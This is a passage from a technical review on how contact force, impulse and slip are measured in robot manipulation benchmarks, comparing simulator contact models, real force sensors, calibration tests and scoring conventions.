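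Because $k$ and $b$ produce an acceleration, the force at a given overlap grows with the mass of the body. Genesis scales contact force this way so that light and heavy bodies respond consistently. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that an object resting in MuJoCo sinks to a depth that doesn't depend on its mass. The default settings are also the same for glass and foam, so a wineglass and a sponge of the same mass hit a counter with the same force unless someone changes them.

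The Drake simulator used a more conventional spring when *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) tested it. With an overlap of depth $\delta$ that grows at a rate $\dot\delta$, the normal force was

$$f_n = k\,(1 + b\,\dot\delta)_+\,\delta_+,$$

where the subscript $+$ turns negative values into zero. The stiffness $k$ is now in newtons per metre, and the force starts from zero at first touch. *From Compliant to Rigid Contact Simulation* (2024) credits Drake with a procedure for setting the softness of contacts from the physical properties of the objects.

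PhysX, Nvidia's physics engine, works with velocities. It solves for impulses that stop the surfaces from approaching each other, and dividing an impulse by the length of the time step gives a force in newtons. Its current solver sweeps through the contacts repeatedly, dividing the time step into smaller ones as it goes. Users set separate iteration counts for positions and velocities.

### One impact under different settings

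Suppose a 1-kilogram object reaches a fixed plate at 0.5 metres per second, as in the earlier mechanics example. For a MuJoCo-style contact with a damping ratio of 1, an impedance near 1 and a time constant $\tau$, the force is greatest at first touch, when the damping acts on the full speed:

$$F_{\text{peak}} \approx \frac{2mv}{\tau}.$$

An idealised velocity-based solver that stops the object within one step of length $h$, without bounce, gives a force of $mv/h$. The table uses both formulas, ignoring gravity and assuming very short time steps for the damped spring.

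| Contact model | Setting | Peak force | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damped spring | Time constant 20 ms | 50 N | 0.57 N·s |
| Damped spring | Time constant 10 ms | 100 N | 0.57 N·s |
| Damped spring | Time constant 5 ms | 200 N | 0.57 N·s |
| Stop in one step | Step 16.7 ms | 30 N | 0.50 N·s |
| Stop in one step | Step 8.3 ms | 60 N | 0.50 N·s |
| Stop in one step | Step 2 ms | 250 N | 0.50 N·s |

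The peak force varies more than eightfold, while the impulse varies by 14%. In any engine, stopping the object takes an impulse of 0.5 newton-seconds, and a bounce can at most double that, but the peak force has no such limit.

With MuJoCo's default time constant, the peak is 50 newtons, the same as for the soft surface in the earlier example. A hardwood shelf simulated with this default would have that same peak, although the hard surface in the example gave 500 newtons. Shortening the time constant raises the peak, but the constant must span at least two physics steps for the simulation to stay stable. With 2-millisecond steps, the peak for this impact cannot go much above 250 newtons.

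Damping affects the impulse more than the other settings do. If the first contact in the table kept its stiffness but lost nearly all its damping, the object would bounce back at almost full speed. The impulse would rise to nearly 1.0 newton-second, and the peak would fall to about 25 newtons.

The number of solver iterations affects the computed contact force when an engine stops before it has a full solution. Bullet can return an unfinished solution when it reaches its iteration limit, whereas Drake's solver had to converge at every step. If an unfinished solve removes only 80% of the remaining approach speed in each 2-millisecond step, the forces on successive steps are 200, 40 and 8 newtons, instead of 250 newtons in a single step. The total impulse is still almost exactly 0.5 newton-seconds.

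Collision shapes can change both quantities because they determine whether a contact happens. Many simulators wrap an object in a convex hull, the smallest shape without hollows that encloses it. A single hull fills in the inside of a mug, so a finger reaching in hits material that doesn't appear in the camera images.

MuJoCo can also introduce error for robot arms because, by default, it sets how soft a contact is using an estimate of how easily each body accelerates in the model's initial pose. The error is usually modest but can become significant when a long chain of joints is far from that pose. An optional setting replaces the estimate with an exact value computed at each step.

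The contact force in a steady push depends much less on these settings. If a hand presses on a table with 30 newtons and nothing moves, the contact forces have to add up to 30 newtons in every engine, though engines can divide that total differently among several contact points.

### Engines compared on the same task

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a grasping experiment by Erez and colleagues, in which a simulated arm and hand with 35 degrees of freedom held a capsule. The team looked for the longest physics step at which the capsule stayed in the hand. Across four engines, this limit varied by a factor of 500, from tens of microseconds to milliseconds, and it was longest in MuJoCo. The same team had written MuJoCo, and they left open whether better tuning would help the engines made for games.

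An engine that holds objects well at long time steps may still model impacts poorly. In a simulated drop of a humanoid robot, the robot sank tens of millimetres into the floor in MuJoCo but stayed above the surface in Dojo, an engine with hard contacts. Stopping over tens of millimetres produces a much lower peak force than stopping at the surface.

*Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* compared simulated impacts in Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet with real ones. According to *ROS-PyBullet Interface* (2022), Drake and PyBullet, the Python version of Bullet, were the better choices, but that project is built on PyBullet, so its summary deserves some caution.

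*Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) re-implemented the main contact models and solvers on shared code, so that differences in the surrounding software would not affect the comparison. Solvers that handle contacts one at a time added false squeezing forces to objects that friction was holding still. These forces oppose one another, so they cancel in the total impulse on the object but can raise the peak force at each finger. The same solvers failed to converge on stacks of cubes with very unequal masses, which is a concern for grasping because a held object is usually much lighter than the arm.

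These results all concern grip, overlap, motion or convergence. They don't provide a factor for converting one engine's peak force into another's.

### From contact points to one number

Even with the engine fixed, a benchmark has to reduce many contact forces to one value. Fan and colleagues publish their formulas for doing this. For each contact $c$, they take the force vector $\mathbf{f}_c$ from MuJoCo, including friction, and keep its magnitude. They label the touching shapes by role (robot, target object, bystander object or furniture), remove contacts already present in the starting scene, and record

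$$s(t) = \max_{c\in\mathcal{C}(t)} \|\mathbf{f}_c(t)\|,$$

where $\mathcal{C}(t)$ is the set of remaining contacts at time $t$. For the force between arm and furniture, the same formula runs over those contacts only.

The general limit covers every remaining contact pair, even two objects that the robot isn't touching. If the robot knocks a jar onto a plate, the force between the jar and the plate counts. This is reasonable for judging harm to the scene, but it means the value reflects more than how hard the robot pressed.

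**Resting contacts.** Removing the contacts present at the start of a trial keeps the weight of a heavy pan out of the score. The formulas don't specify whether a removed pair stays out for the whole trial. If it does, when a robot presses a plate into the table, the score includes the force between hand and plate but not the force between plate and table. Even with this filter, 17 of the 22,500 trials broke a limit in the first recorded frame, before the robot could have caused it. Twelve came from one LIBERO starting state with a force above 200 newtons, and the other five from one RoboCasa-365 starting state. Fan and colleagues left these trials in their results, where they change a safety rate by at most half a percentage point.

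**Contact points.** MuJoCo computes force at individual contact points, and two flat surfaces usually touch at several. Fan and colleagues describe a maximum over "contact pairs" but define the force for each contact, so their formula could mean either the largest force at one point or the largest total force for one pair.

The paper's appendix refers to values at each simulator step, but the paper measures the length of violations in control steps. Each stored value could be a single reading or the largest from the 25 physics steps in a control step, assuming MuJoCo's default step length of 2 milliseconds. A violation recorded as lasting one control step could therefore have lasted only 2 milliseconds.

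**Filtering.** The force formula has no smoothing, although Fan and colleagues average the hand's position over five steps before calculating its speed. Averaging force the same way would reduce a single reading of 500 newtons, with zeros in the other four steps, to 100 newtons, which is within the limit.

These choices can change whether a contact passes or fails. Suppose the flat base of a bottle hits a shelf with a constant total force of 300 newtons for 10 milliseconds, split equally among four contact points, and the whole impact occurs within one control step.

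| Convention | Reported peak | Verdict at 200 N |
|---|---|---|
| Points added, every physics step | 300 N | Broken, severity 0.5 |
| Largest single point, every physics step | 75 N | Met |
| Points added, averaged over the control step | 60 N | Met |
| Points added, one reading per control step | 300 N or 0 | Broken in 20% of cases |

All four conventions are plausible, and a paper could describe any of them as "peak contact force".

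Fan and colleagues attribute the smoothing of brief impacts to MuJoCo resolving contact only once per step. Halving the time constant of every contact in RoboCasa-365 would roughly double the peaks of brief impacts, which for those impacts is the same as halving the force limit. In Fan and colleagues' rescoring, discussed earlier, a limit of 100 newtons cut the safety rate by nearly half. A shorter time constant would probably have a smaller effect, because the force of steady pushes would not change, but it could still move the safety rate by many percentage points without any change in the policies. Comparisons between policies are more reliable, since all of them ran with the same engine settings.

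### One damage formula in two engines

Balaji and colleagues run their damage model in both OmniGibson, which uses Nvidia's software, and RoboCasa, which uses MuJoCo. The model adds the magnitudes of the contact forces instead of taking the largest, so a force split among four points gives the same load as it would at one point, provided the four forces act in the same direction.

The shared code defines load, damage and health the same way in both simulators, but different engines compute the forces. Under the published settings, a plate loses 10 health points for each newton of load above 50. If a 1-kilogram plate lands at 0.5 metres per second, the idealised one-step solver from the table gives 30 newtons and no damage with a 16.7-millisecond step. With a 2-millisecond step, it gives 250 newtons, which causes 20 times the damage needed to destroy the plate. (These step lengths are illustrative,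 not the benchmark's settings.) Because the formula subtracts the threshold before summing, the difference in peak force determines whether the plate breaks.

Health scores also differ in scope, since only those in OmniGibson include damage from heat and liquids.

Ten of the benchmark's 21 task designs exist in both simulators, but the published tests of the GR00T policy used four tasks in OmniGibson and four different ones in RoboCasa. GR00T safely opened the cabinet door in RoboCasa more often than the microwave door in OmniGibson, but the difference could come from the doors, the damage settings or the physics engines. Replaying one scripted motion on a shared task, with matching objects and damage settings, would help to isolate the physics engine's effect.

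### Settings to publish with a force figure

A simulator's name alone does not identify its physics. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that Isaac Lab, Nvidia's robot-learning framework, can run experiments on either PhysX or a version of MuJoCo's contact model, and that the two make different contact errors. The Isaac Lab paper gives no physics time step or iteration count for any task.

| What to report | Why another group needs it |
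|---|---|
| Engine, version and solver | One framework can run several contact models |
| Physics step, substeps and control step | They limit how high and how brief a peak can be |
| Stiffness, damping and impedance for each material | They set the peak of an impact |
| Iteration limit and remaining solver error | An unfinished solve spreads a blow over several steps |
| Collision shapes and contact margin | Force can begin before the visible surfaces meet |
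| Pairs, points, resting contacts, reading times and filter | They turn many forces into one number |

A group should publish the values the engine used, which may differ from those in the group's script. Newton converts a user's stiffness and damping into MuJoCo's time constant and damping ratio, but uses MuJoCo's defaults if either is zero or negative. It also resolves solver options through three levels of priority. Newton users have to request contact forces separately after a step. MuJoCo has a built-in check for solver error that works backwards from the computed motion to the forces at each step and records any mismatch.

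### A drop test for every simulator

A simple calibration test would let groups compare force figures across engines. A rigid 1-kilogram block with a flat base falls 13 millimetres onto a fixed plate, hitting it at 0.5 metres per second. The benchmark records the contact with the same code it uses to score trials.

Once the block has settled, the total force should be 9.8 newtons in any engine. If the code reports about 2.5 newtons, it is probably taking the largest force among four contact points. If it reports zero, it may be filtering out the pair as a resting contact.

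The impact provides a check on the measured impulse. The contact impulse, minus the block's weight times the contact's duration, should equal the block's mass times its change in velocity. The weight matters because it contributes 0.39 newton-seconds over a 40-millisecond contact. This balance holds for both soft and hard contacts, so a mismatch points to an error in how the code reads or adds forces.

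Peak force has no single correct value in simulation, so the benchmark should report it at several time steps. If halving the time step nearly doubles the peak, the peak mostly reflects the time step. Repeating a drop test from slightly different heights shows how much the peak depends on when the impact occurs between readings.

The test also needs more than one mass. The table compares a MuJoCo-style contact that has a 20-millisecond time constant to an undamped spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre. Both cases use a speed of 0.5 metres per second and leave out the block's weight.

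| Mass | MuJoCo-style contact | Fixed spring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 kg | 12.5 N | 25 N |
| 1 kg | 50 N | 50 N |
| 4 kg | 200 N | 100 N |

Two simulators tuned to give the same peak force for the 1-kilogram block would still differ by a factor of two for the lighter and heavier blocks, because the peak grows in proportion to mass in the MuJoCo-style contact but only with the square root of mass for the fixed spring. Dropping a real block onto a plate with a force sensor underneath would show which relationship is closer for a given material.

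## Measuring contact on real robots

Unlike a simulator, which can list the force at every contact in a scene, a real robot can measure only the forces that reach its sensors. The position of a sensor therefore determines which contacts it can detect.

| Instrument | What it measures | Readings per second (examples) | What to subtract | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist force-torque sensor | Total force and torque beyond the wrist | 1,000 | Weight and inertia of the hand and its load | Forearm contacts, finger squeeze |
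| Joint torques or motor currents | Total load on each joint | 15–50 | Weight, inertia and friction of the arm, plus the load | Brief blows, opposing forces |
| Tactile fingertips | Local pressure or deformation | 25 | The reading with no contact | Contacts away from the fingertips |
| Load cell under a fixture | Total force on that fixture | About 1,000 | Weight of the fixture | Contacts anywhere else |
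| Device for testing collaborative robots | Force or pressure on a stand-in body part | 1,000 | Nothing for the robot's load | Sliding contact, blows below its trigger |

The reading rate sets only an upper limit on how quickly a force can change and still be measured accurately, because filters and the sensor's own vibration also blur short forces. Even a perfect sensor taking 1,000 readings a second would record a peak between 439 and 500 newtons for the 3.1-millisecond, 500-newton blow in the earlier example.

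### Wrist sensors and the mass they carry

*Learning Physical Interaction* (Shan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of force and touch in robot learning, explains how a wrist sensor works. A small elastic structure in the sensor bends under load, and strain gauges convert the bending into electrical signals. Calibration turns these signals into three forces and three torques, together called a wrench.

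The sensor also carries the hand and whatever the hand holds. If their combined mass is $m$, their acceleration is $\mathbf{a}$, gravity is $\mathbf{g}$ and the arm pushes on them through the sensor with force $\mathbf{F}_s$, the force from the surroundings is

$$\mathbf{F}_c = m(\mathbf{a} - \mathbf{g}) - \mathbf{F}_s.$$

Suppose a 0.7-kilogram gripper carries a half-kilogram bottle sideways at 0.5 metres per second, and a shelf stops both in 5 milliseconds while the arm keeps pushing with 30 newtons. Stopping the 1.2 kilograms takes an average of 120 newtons, so the shelf exerts an average of 150 newtons on the bottle. The wrist sensor measures only the arm's 30 newtons, so a benchmark that corrects its readings for weight but not inertia would record 30 newtons instead of 150.

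Correcting for inertia requires either an accelerometer in the hand or differentiating joint positions twice, which amplifies noise. No correction can recover how hard two fingers squeeze an object from the wrist sensor's readings, because the fingers' opposing forces cancel before they reach the wrist. The sensor also doesn't measure the force when the forearm hits a cabinet, because that load passes to the robot's base without going through the wrist.

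### Force from joint torques

Many arms have no wrist sensor but do measure or estimate the torque in each joint. *IMPACT* (2026) describes the usual calculation. Software predicts the torques that the arm's own weight, motion and friction should produce, and subtracts them from the measured torques. It then finds the wrench $\mathbf{w}$ at the hand that best explains the remainder:

$$\boldsymbol{\tau}_{\text{measured}} - \boldsymbol{\tau}_{\text{model}} \approx \mathbf{J}^{\top}\mathbf{w},$$

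where the matrix $\mathbf{J}$ describes how joint motion moves the hand in the current pose. The result is noisy, and *IMPACT* filters it so that only slow forces remain.

A shifting zero point can be a bigger problem than noise. *ForceHarness* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used this calculation on a Franka FR3 arm to let general-purpose AI models handle objects by force. With the arm at rest, the estimate varied by only 0.03 to 0.05 newtons, but its zero point shifted by several newtons with the direction of approach, friction and wrist angle. Filtering cannot remove this offset because it changes too slowly.

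Their remedy is to reset the force reading to zero before each contact, let the arm relax for 0.8 seconds afterwards, and average the readings over the next half second. Relaxing the arm cut the median difference between successive readings with an empty hand from 1.07 newtons to 0.08. One task is to sort bottles of 294, 204 and 160 grams, and the two lightest differ in weight by only 0.43 newtons. The procedure can detect that difference, but it measures steady loads after the motion has stopped and cannot recover the peak force of an impact.

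Contact on the forearm also changes the joint torques. Because the calculation of hand force from these torques assumes that all contact is at the hand, a knock on the forearm appears falsely as a force at the hand. Sun and colleagues guard against this by ending a trial when more than 3 newton-metres of joint torque cannot be explained by any wrench at the hand.

Motor current can substitute for a torque sensor, but it is less accurate. In bench tests for *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025), the typical error was 0.164 newton-metres from current and 0.032 from a sensor in the joint. Learned corrections can reduce the error. During pin insertion in *Fine Robotic Manipulation without Force/Torque Sensor* (2023), a standard model-based estimate was off by about 3 to 7 newtons along each axis, while a neural network using joint currents was off by about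 1 to 2 newtons. The network was trained only on slow movements, so these errors may not hold for impacts.

*NeuralActuator* (2026) reports average force errors of 0.26 to 0.42 newtons while a Franka arm lifted and held 200 to 600 grams. The calculation uses a later recorded state of the robot, so it can't be used for live control, but this would not be a problem for scoring stored trials in a benchmark.

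### Fingers, fixtures and stand-in body parts

Fingertip sensors can measure each side of a squeeze separately. Some use a camera to watch a soft surface deform, and others use a grid of pressure-sensitive elements. Shan and colleagues note that static pressure maps can miss short events, which sensors for vibration or acceleration detect better. Converting the signals to newtons can also be difficult. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation with Tactile Sensory* (2021) describes a sensor whose response to force was so non-linear that the researchers reduced its readings to contact or no contact.

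Force can also be estimated from a finger's joint positions, since a finger that meets an object moves less than commanded. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation*, trained a network to estimate force from this shortfall, with an average error of 0.25 newtons over a range of 0 to 20 newtons. The error on new recordings is probably higher, because neighbouring moments of one recording could fall in both the training and test data. The method can also miss large changes in force when a load runs through the finger's structure instead of turning its joints, because the joint positions barely move.

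Their box-moving test produced unsafe successes on hardware. With fixed finger commands, the robot placed the box on the shelf in all 10 trials but pulled open a taped seam in three. When it used force estimates to adjust each finger, it placed the box in all 10 trials without damage. The difference of three trials in 10 could be due to chance.

Devices for testing collaborative robots take the place of a person's hand or arm. The device in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* has a spring and a soft layer that imitate the back of a hand. It measures forces from 20 to 500 newtons to within 3 newtons, but it starts recording only when the force reaches 20 newtons, so it misses the start of every collision.

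Readings from such devices vary widely. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports a mean force of 98 newtons, with a standard deviation of 44, across 60 impacts at 0.4 metres per second. The researchers attribute the spread to small differences in alignment and in the timing of the stop command. After correcting for extra foam on the device, they estimate the force at 117 ± 53 newtons and consider their predictions of 175 and 210 newtons conservative. But if the corrected forces were roughly normally distributed, about one impact in seven would exceed 175 newtons.

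Impact force also depends on the robot's position. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) found that impact forces varied by more than 100% across the workspace of two commercial arms, with higher forces at low heights and close to the base. A measurement at one point therefore cannot represent a whole task.

### Moving nine simulated signals to hardware

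Fan and colleagues worked out what a real robot would need in order to supply the nine signals behind their eight safety limits. The counts differ because the slip and tilt limits both use the grip and height signals.

| Signal | Source on a real robot | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper touching an object | Grasp flag, or finger width and grip force | Directly available |
| Largest joint torque | Torque sensors or motor currents | Directly available |
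| Arm touching itself | Joint angles and a model of the arm's shape | Directly available |
| Force between arm and furniture | Joint torques and a model of the scene | Recalibration |
| Force between held object and furniture | Wrist sensor, corrected for the load | Recalibration |
| Largest force at any contact | Larger of the two estimates above | Recalibration, partial coverage |
| Tilt of the held object | Wrist orientation or a camera | Recalibration |
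| Height of the object above the table | Hand height minus table height | Recalibration |
| Movement of other objects | Motion capture, markers or several cameras | Added sensor |

Joint torque, self-contact and the gripper signal are the easiest to measure on a real robot, but they would be the least useful for detecting violations. Few of the simulated violations involved joint torque or self-contact, and the gripper signal only determines when the slip and tilt limits apply.

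Besides correcting the scale, recalibration has to account for conditions where an estimate fails and for sensors the robot lacks. Wrist orientation gives a bottle's tilt only while the bottle doesn't twist between the fingers. Hand height is no longer useful once the robot lets go. On arms without joint-torque sensing, measuring the force between arm and furniture may require a touch-sensitive skin or sensors on the furniture.

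Two gaps would remain even with perfect calibration. Robot-mounted sensors measure the resultant force, whereas the simulated score uses the largest force at any single contact. If a hand wedged in a cupboard presses one wall with 250 newtons and the opposite wall with 240, the resultant is 10 newtons, below the 200-newton limit. If the hand presses two shelves in the same direction with 150 newtons each, the resultant is 300 newtons, although neither contact exceeds the limit. Knowing where the contacts are doesn't solve this, because adding equal and opposite forces along the line between two contacts leaves the wrench (the net force and torque) unchanged.

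The other gap is contact between two objects in the scene, such as a knocked jar and a plate. The simulated limit includes these forces, but no sensor on the robot can measure them. Fan and colleagues suggest putting sensors on those objects or reporting the limit for a smaller set of contacts. In their small hardware trial, on an arm without calibrated force sensing, they dropped the force limits and scored slips and pushed objects from video.

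### NIST's force-control tests

Instrumented fixtures have a longer history in industrial robotics. *Benchmarking Robot Force Control Capabilities* (Falco, Marvel and colleagues, 2016), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed measures for robots that control force. For assembly, these included the maximum and average force on the parts, along with success rate and completion time. The researchers mounted the test surface on a separate six-axis load cell because the robots' own readings depend on the system under test.

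In one test, a robot moves until it touches the surface and then tries to hold a set force. The overshoot is the peak force minus the force at which the robot settles. The steady-state error is the typical difference between the measured and requested force after that. Two commercial arms repeated each test 32 times:

| Robot and direction | Requested force | Mean overshoot | Steady-state error |
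|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1, sideways | 70 N | −0.7 N | 1.9 N |
| Robot 1, downwards | 70 N | 165 N | 0.9 N |
| Robot 2, sideways | 75 N | 0.3 N | 17 N |
| Robot 2, downwards | 75 N | 248 N | 1.3 N |

When pressing downwards, Robot 2 first hit the surface with more than 300 newtons, then settled at almost exactly 75. Even with a target of 1 newton, Robot 1 overshot by 52 newtons. Falco and colleagues suspect that gravity affected control in that direction. They had not tuned the robots for best performance, so the results illustrate the test and are not a ranking of the products.

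In another test, the robots had to slide a tool over sloping surfaces at a constant force. At the slowest speed, Robot 2's typical error was 15.6 newtons relative to the requested 25 newtons, but 10.9 newtons relative to its own average force. The difference between the squares of these errors implies that its average force was about 11 newtons above or below the requested force. A log based on the robot's own force reading might not reveal this offset.

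NIST's current project, *Grasping, Manipulation, and Contact Safety Performance of Robotic Systems*, adds contact with people. It uses a device that measures force and pressure and is covered in material that imitates human tissue. The project is also developing soft sensors to make these measurements more accurate. NIST also helped write ISO/PAS 5672, a 2023 specification for measuring force and pressure when robots touch people. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the specification covers the measuring devices and the analysis of their readings but excludes friction and shearing.

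For manipulation, the project is developing standard tests of grasp strength and assembly. It also plans to compare insertion systems by applied force against completion time, and to use physical tests to validate simulators of contact-heavy tasks. The project page lists no results from the physical tests yet.

### A chiselling task with a quality grade

*A Hierarchical Approach to Imitation Learning for Manipulation Tasks* (Shukla, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) uses peak force in scoring a real task. One arm works a chisel under an aluminium sheet while another peels the sheet away. Sixteen magnets hold the sheet down and release one by one, roughly like a breaking glue bond. A force sensor on the chisel arm takes 1,000 readings a second.

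A trial counts as complete if the sheet comes off without a safety stop or human help. One evaluator then grades it from video and force logs:

| Grade | Peak force | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Below 30 N | Stable contact, no slip, no visible gouging |
| 2 | 30 N to below 40 N | At most minor jerks or one brief slip, no visible damage |
| 1 | 40 N or more | Repeated slips or a skidding tool also lead to this grade |
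| 0 | – | Safety stop |

A complete trial is a success only with a grade of 2 or 3. Each method had 15 trials on familiar sheet shapes:

| Method | Completed | Successful | Mean peak force |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method, force feedback at 60 Hz | 100% | 100% | 27.7 N |
| Reactive Diffusion Policy, force feedback at 20 Hz | 100% | 33% | 44.7 N |
| Diffusion Policy with force input | 87% | 20% | 46.0 N |
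| Diffusion Policy without force input | 67% | 13% | 50.5 N |

The top two methods would tie if ranked by completion alone. The mean peak forces exclude aborted trials, so they may understate how hard the two weakest methods pressed.

Shukla and colleagues published the peak force and grade for all 30 trials of the top two methods. Grading by force band alone would not have changed any of these grades, so the checks for slip and damage did not affect this comparison. If force alone set the grade, moving the success boundary from 40 newtons to 35 would cut Reactive Diffusion Policy's successes from five to none, and moving it to 50 would raise them to 11. The new method never exceeded 33 newtons, so it would keep its 15 successes in both cases.

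The protocol also counts two kinds of failure separately, unsafe completions and aborts. In 10 trials on unfamiliar shapes, the new method had seven successes, two unsafe completions and one abort. Reactive Diffusion Policy had one success, six unsafe completions and three aborts.

### Simulated and measured force on the same task

Few experiments compare simulated and measured force under the same commands. Cha and colleagues had one robot finger tap a surface three times in MuJoCo and on hardware, with the same commands, starting position, control settings and effort limit. The root-mean-square error between the two force curves was 5.3 newtons, nearly as much as the 6-newton grip threshold in their box task. Part of this error could come from timing, because two identical spikes a few milliseconds apart also produce a large error. The test covered only one finger and one sequence.

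Simulations agree better with real measurements after calibration, but that agreement is less surprising. For example, He and colleagues closely matched real and simulated pushes on a manikin by tuning the simulated tissue. They didn't measure how the manikin recovered after each push, so they make no claim about unloading or lost energy. *Towards Transferring Tactile-based Continuous Force Control Policies from Simulation to Robot* (2023) repeats real grasps in MuJoCo and multiplies the simulated force by a scaling factor to match softer objects.

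*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) reports similar distributions of fingertip force on a real and a simulated hand, after calibration with known forces at each fingertip. *Factory* (2022) makes a looser comparison. Its simulated robot tightened nuts with forces in the middle of the range that people had produced with an instrumented wrench. Similar distributions show that typical forces are realistic, but not that any particular contact has the right peak force.

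Impacts are harder to reproduce in simulation. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* found that simulators captured a tossed cube surprisingly well when it landed without bouncing, but generally failed to reproduce elastic bounces. This limits comparisons of impulse, because impulse depends on the rebound. Schempp and colleagues found that their force-smoothness measure depended especially on accurate models of contact and friction. How their simulation divided objects into collision shapes also changed the calculated forces.

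Improvements in simulation can carry over to real robots even when the force values don't match. *InsertAnything* (2026) trained policies entirely in simulation to insert tightly fitting parts. On a real robot, force feedback raised the success rate from 68.9% to 84.4% and lowered the mean peak force from 3.08 to 2.65 newtons.

### A common bandwidth

Simulated and measured forces should cover the same contacts and be smoothed in the same way before they are compared. It is easier to limit the simulation to what the hardware can measure than to make the hardware measure everything the simulation can. Sun and colleagues do this in their simulated benchmark by giving the robot a virtual wrist sensor with added noise and an offset that changes from trial to trial.

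For impacts, a reasonable choice is to record at least 500 force readings a second, both in simulation and on the real robot, and average them over a sliding 10-millisecond window. The average mainly keeps force changes slower than about 44 hertz. In the earlier example of a 1-kilogram object that stops without bouncing, an idealised solver gave a peak of 250 newtons with a 2-millisecond step and 60 newtons with an 8.3-millisecond step. The highest 10-millisecond average is 50 newtons in both cases, because the same impulse of 0.5 newton-seconds falls inside the window. A real object with the same mass and speed would also give 50 newtons if it stopped within 10 milliseconds without bouncing, however hard the surface.

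| Quantity | Comparable across simulation and hardware? |
|---|---|
| Steady pressing or holding force | Yes, averaged over half a second |
| Impulse of a blow | Yes, if the rebound matches and the log corrects for inertia |
| Highest 10-millisecond average force | Yes, under the same conditions as impulse |
| Time above a force limit | Only for presses much longer than the averaging window |
| Raw peak of a brief blow | No, report within one platform |
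| Force smoothness | No, report within one platform |
| Largest force at any single contact | No, unless sensors cover every contact |
| Force between two scene objects | Only if one of them has its own sensor |

Only the steady force is safe to compare when joint-torque estimates are slow. A "platform" here also includes the sensor, its mounting and its filter, because replacing a wrist sensor with joint-torque estimates can change the recorded peak force even if the robot repeats the same movement.

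## Slip and grip force in simulation and on hardware

A robot can drop an object by squeezing too little or crush it by squeezing too much. A benchmark that records only slips therefore favours policies that squeeze everything hard, and recording only grip force favours policies that barely hold on.

Suppose two fingers press on an object of mass $m$ from the sides and lift it with an upward acceleration $a$. By the friction limit described earlier, each finger must press with at least

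$$F_{\min} = \frac{m(g+a)}{2\mu}.$$

Holding a 0.5-kilogram object still takes at least 4.9 newtons per finger at a friction coefficient of 0.5, as given earlier, and about 9.8 newtons at 0.25. If the object's wall buckles at 8 newtons per finger, the robot has a safe range of about 3 newtons at the higher friction, but at the lower friction any grip strong enough to hold the object would buckle it.

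### Four definitions of slip

Benchmarks detect slip in different ways, and each method misses some slips.

| Method | What counts as a slip | What it misses or miscounts |
|---|---|---|
| Relative motion | The object moves more than a stated distance relative to the fingers | Misses sliding at the edge of the contact before the whole object moves; counts intended turning in the hand |
| Downward movement | The object drops by more than 2 cm | Misses sideways slides, rotation and shorter slides |
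| Video | A person sees the object slide or fall | Misses slides of a few millimetres or behind the fingers |
| Tactile signal | The sensor's surface moves in a way that indicates sliding | Misses contact outside the sensor pad; can mistake stretching for sliding |

In camera-based tactile fingertips, a sideways load stretches the soft surface and moves the markers printed on it before the object slides. A policy can use this motion to predict slip, but the benchmark needs a rule to distinguish stretching from sliding. Simulated markers may not reproduce that difference realistically. *Tacinf* uses a fast approximation of marker motion and states that a different simulator, HydroShear, models the change from sticking to slipping.

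### A simulated rule with no violations

The 2-centimetre rule comes from Fan and colleagues, who describe breaking it as evidence that a grasp is slipping before the object obviously drops. No LIBERO trial broke the rule.

This result is weak evidence of how often objects slipped, because the rule uses the object's height above the table, not its position relative to the fingers. While the gripper is touching something, the object must not be more than 2 centimetres below a baseline height. If the robot lifts a bottle 20 centimetres and the bottle then slides 5 centimetres down through the fingers, it is still 15 centimetres above the table, so it passes. If the baseline is the tabletop, an object could break the rule only by sinking through the table or going over its edge.

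The results fit that reading. One LIBERO task starts with a bowl on top of a cabinet and ends with it on a plate below. If the baseline were the bowl's starting height, lowering the bowl to the plate would break the rule in nearly every successful trial, but no trial broke it. The rule applies only during gripper contact, so it also does not count an object that falls cleanly out of the hand.

Subtracting the hand's height from the object's height would fix the main problem, because the difference changes only when the object moves in the grip or the hand tilts. The simulator already records both positions.

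### Twenty-eight lifts by a small real arm

Fan and colleagues ran their small hardware trial on an SO-101, a low-cost arm with five joints and a gripper. They trained the policy SmolVLA on 200 demonstrations recorded on the same arm. They then tested it 10 times with each of four packaged items, which it had to pick up from a table with other objects on it and put in a box.

One researcher labelled each trial once, using video from a front camera and a wrist camera. The researcher recorded a slip if the item visibly slid in the fingers or fell before its planned release over the box.

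| Item | Successes | Slips or drops | Unsafe successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry jello | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 lifts | 1 |
| Butter | 7 of 10 | 2 of 7 lifts | 2 |
| Fruit punch | 5 of 10 | 0 of 5 lifts | 0 |
| Blue can | 4 of 10 | 3 of 6 lifts | 1 |
| All | 26 of 40 | 6 of 28 lifts | 4 |

In all four unsafe successes, the item slipped or dropped too early but still ended up in the box. In one, the butter turned in the fingers, and the robot also moved another object. The remaining two slips happened in the only two of the 14 failed trials where the robot lifted the item.

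The sample is small, so the 95% Wilson intervals are wide, at 10 to 40% for the share of lifts with a slip and 6 to 34% for the share of successes that were unsafe. Both intervals pool the four items, although the blue can slipped in half of its lifts and the fruit punch in none.

The 6 slips in 28 lifts on the real arm and the zero in simulation are not comparable, so they do not show that the simulator's grip is unrealistically good. SmolVLA ran in both settings, but with different training data, arms and objects. The definitions of a slip differ even more, because a visible slide of 1 centimetre counts on the real arm, while one of 5 centimetres can go uncounted in simulation. The real rate also covers only lifts by one policy, while the simulated rate covers thousands of trials by 18 policies. A fair comparison would apply one definition to the same task on both platforms.

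The pilot shows that slips can occur even when the success rate is 100%, as it was for the strawberry jello.

### Tabero's four force measures

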